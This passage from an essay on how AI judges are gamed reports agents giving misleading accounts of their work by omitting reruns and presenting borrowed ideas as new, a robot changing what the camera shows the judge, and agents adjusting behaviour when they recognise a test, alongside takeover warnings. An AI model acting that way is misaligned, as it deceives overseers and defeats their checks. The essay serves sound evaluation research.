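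A judge that read only these reports would probably have rewarded agents for leaving out the reruns and presenting borrowed ideas as new. Owen and Bye didn't test such a judge, and one research task can't show how common this behaviour is. They also say it is unclear how much of it was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. But their account shows that checking a report for false statements isn't enough, because these reports were misleading mainly in what they omitted, and finding the omissions required the transcripts and the code.

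The same problem arises when a judge of computer use relies on the agent's final answer. WebJudge excludes the answer because it may contain invented claims. The Universal Verifier uses the answer but gives screenshots priority when the two conflict. It rarely marks failed tasks as successful, which suggests that an agent's answer can be useful if the judge also has evidence to check it against.

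### Evidence an agent can change

A judge of generated images assesses the image itself, while a judge of agent behaviour uses a screenshot or video as evidence about something else, such as whether a robot is holding an object. Like an image generator, an agent can exploit errors in how the judge interprets a picture, but it can also change which picture the judge gets. The robot hand did this without altering the camera or the reward model. If the decisive fact is out of view, a more accurate image judge may not help, but a second camera or a direct check of the result might.

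Runs are also long. A web task can produce hundreds of screenshots, and the important mistake may be visible in only one. People miss such mistakes too. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasons, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the judge, but much of the change probably came from noticing failures they had overlooked.

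The other difference is that some agents can reason about being judged. Image generators and the robots above found their exploits through optimisation, without understanding the score. Before reporting their results, the agents in Epoch AI's test wrote about the effect of rerunning their experiments. Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

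Held-out judges exposed most exploits of image judges. They work well on images partly because the generator has no information about them and produces the same sort of pictures whichever judge scores them. If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, good results on a held-out test are weaker evidence of its behaviour elsewhere. The history of image judges doesn't show how large this effect might be.

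### Will better checks be enough?

The hopeful view is that exploitation of these judges is an engineering problem. Judges that look at more evidence pass fewer failed runs, and the changes that helped are mostly ordinary, such as giving the judge examples of failure, checking files directly and setting a separate requirement for each part of the task. The strongest support comes from SOLE-R1 and the altered video in *CriticHack*, because both trained robots against the improved judge. The results for computer-use judges are less conclusive because they measure accuracy on finished runs, not what happens when an agent keeps optimising against the judge.

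Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper and now a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, is much more worried. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026), reporting on the lectures in *'Sock puppets'*, explains that the concern is about incentives. Training rewards a system for a high score, which is not the same as helping people, and more complex systems are learning to game the grading.

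In an interview the same month, summarised by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, he argued that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under control. He and the optimists disagree more about how long better checks will keep working than about whether they work now.

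The evidence on judges supports only part of his warning. It shows that training finds errors in judges that had seemed accurate, and that language-model agents sometimes knowingly inflate a score. His forecast also depends on how fast AI improves and how well companies protect their models, which these experiments don't address. The hopeful view would be more convincing if a capable language-model agent trained for a long time against one of the new computer-use judges and independent checks of the machine still confirmed the reported successes.
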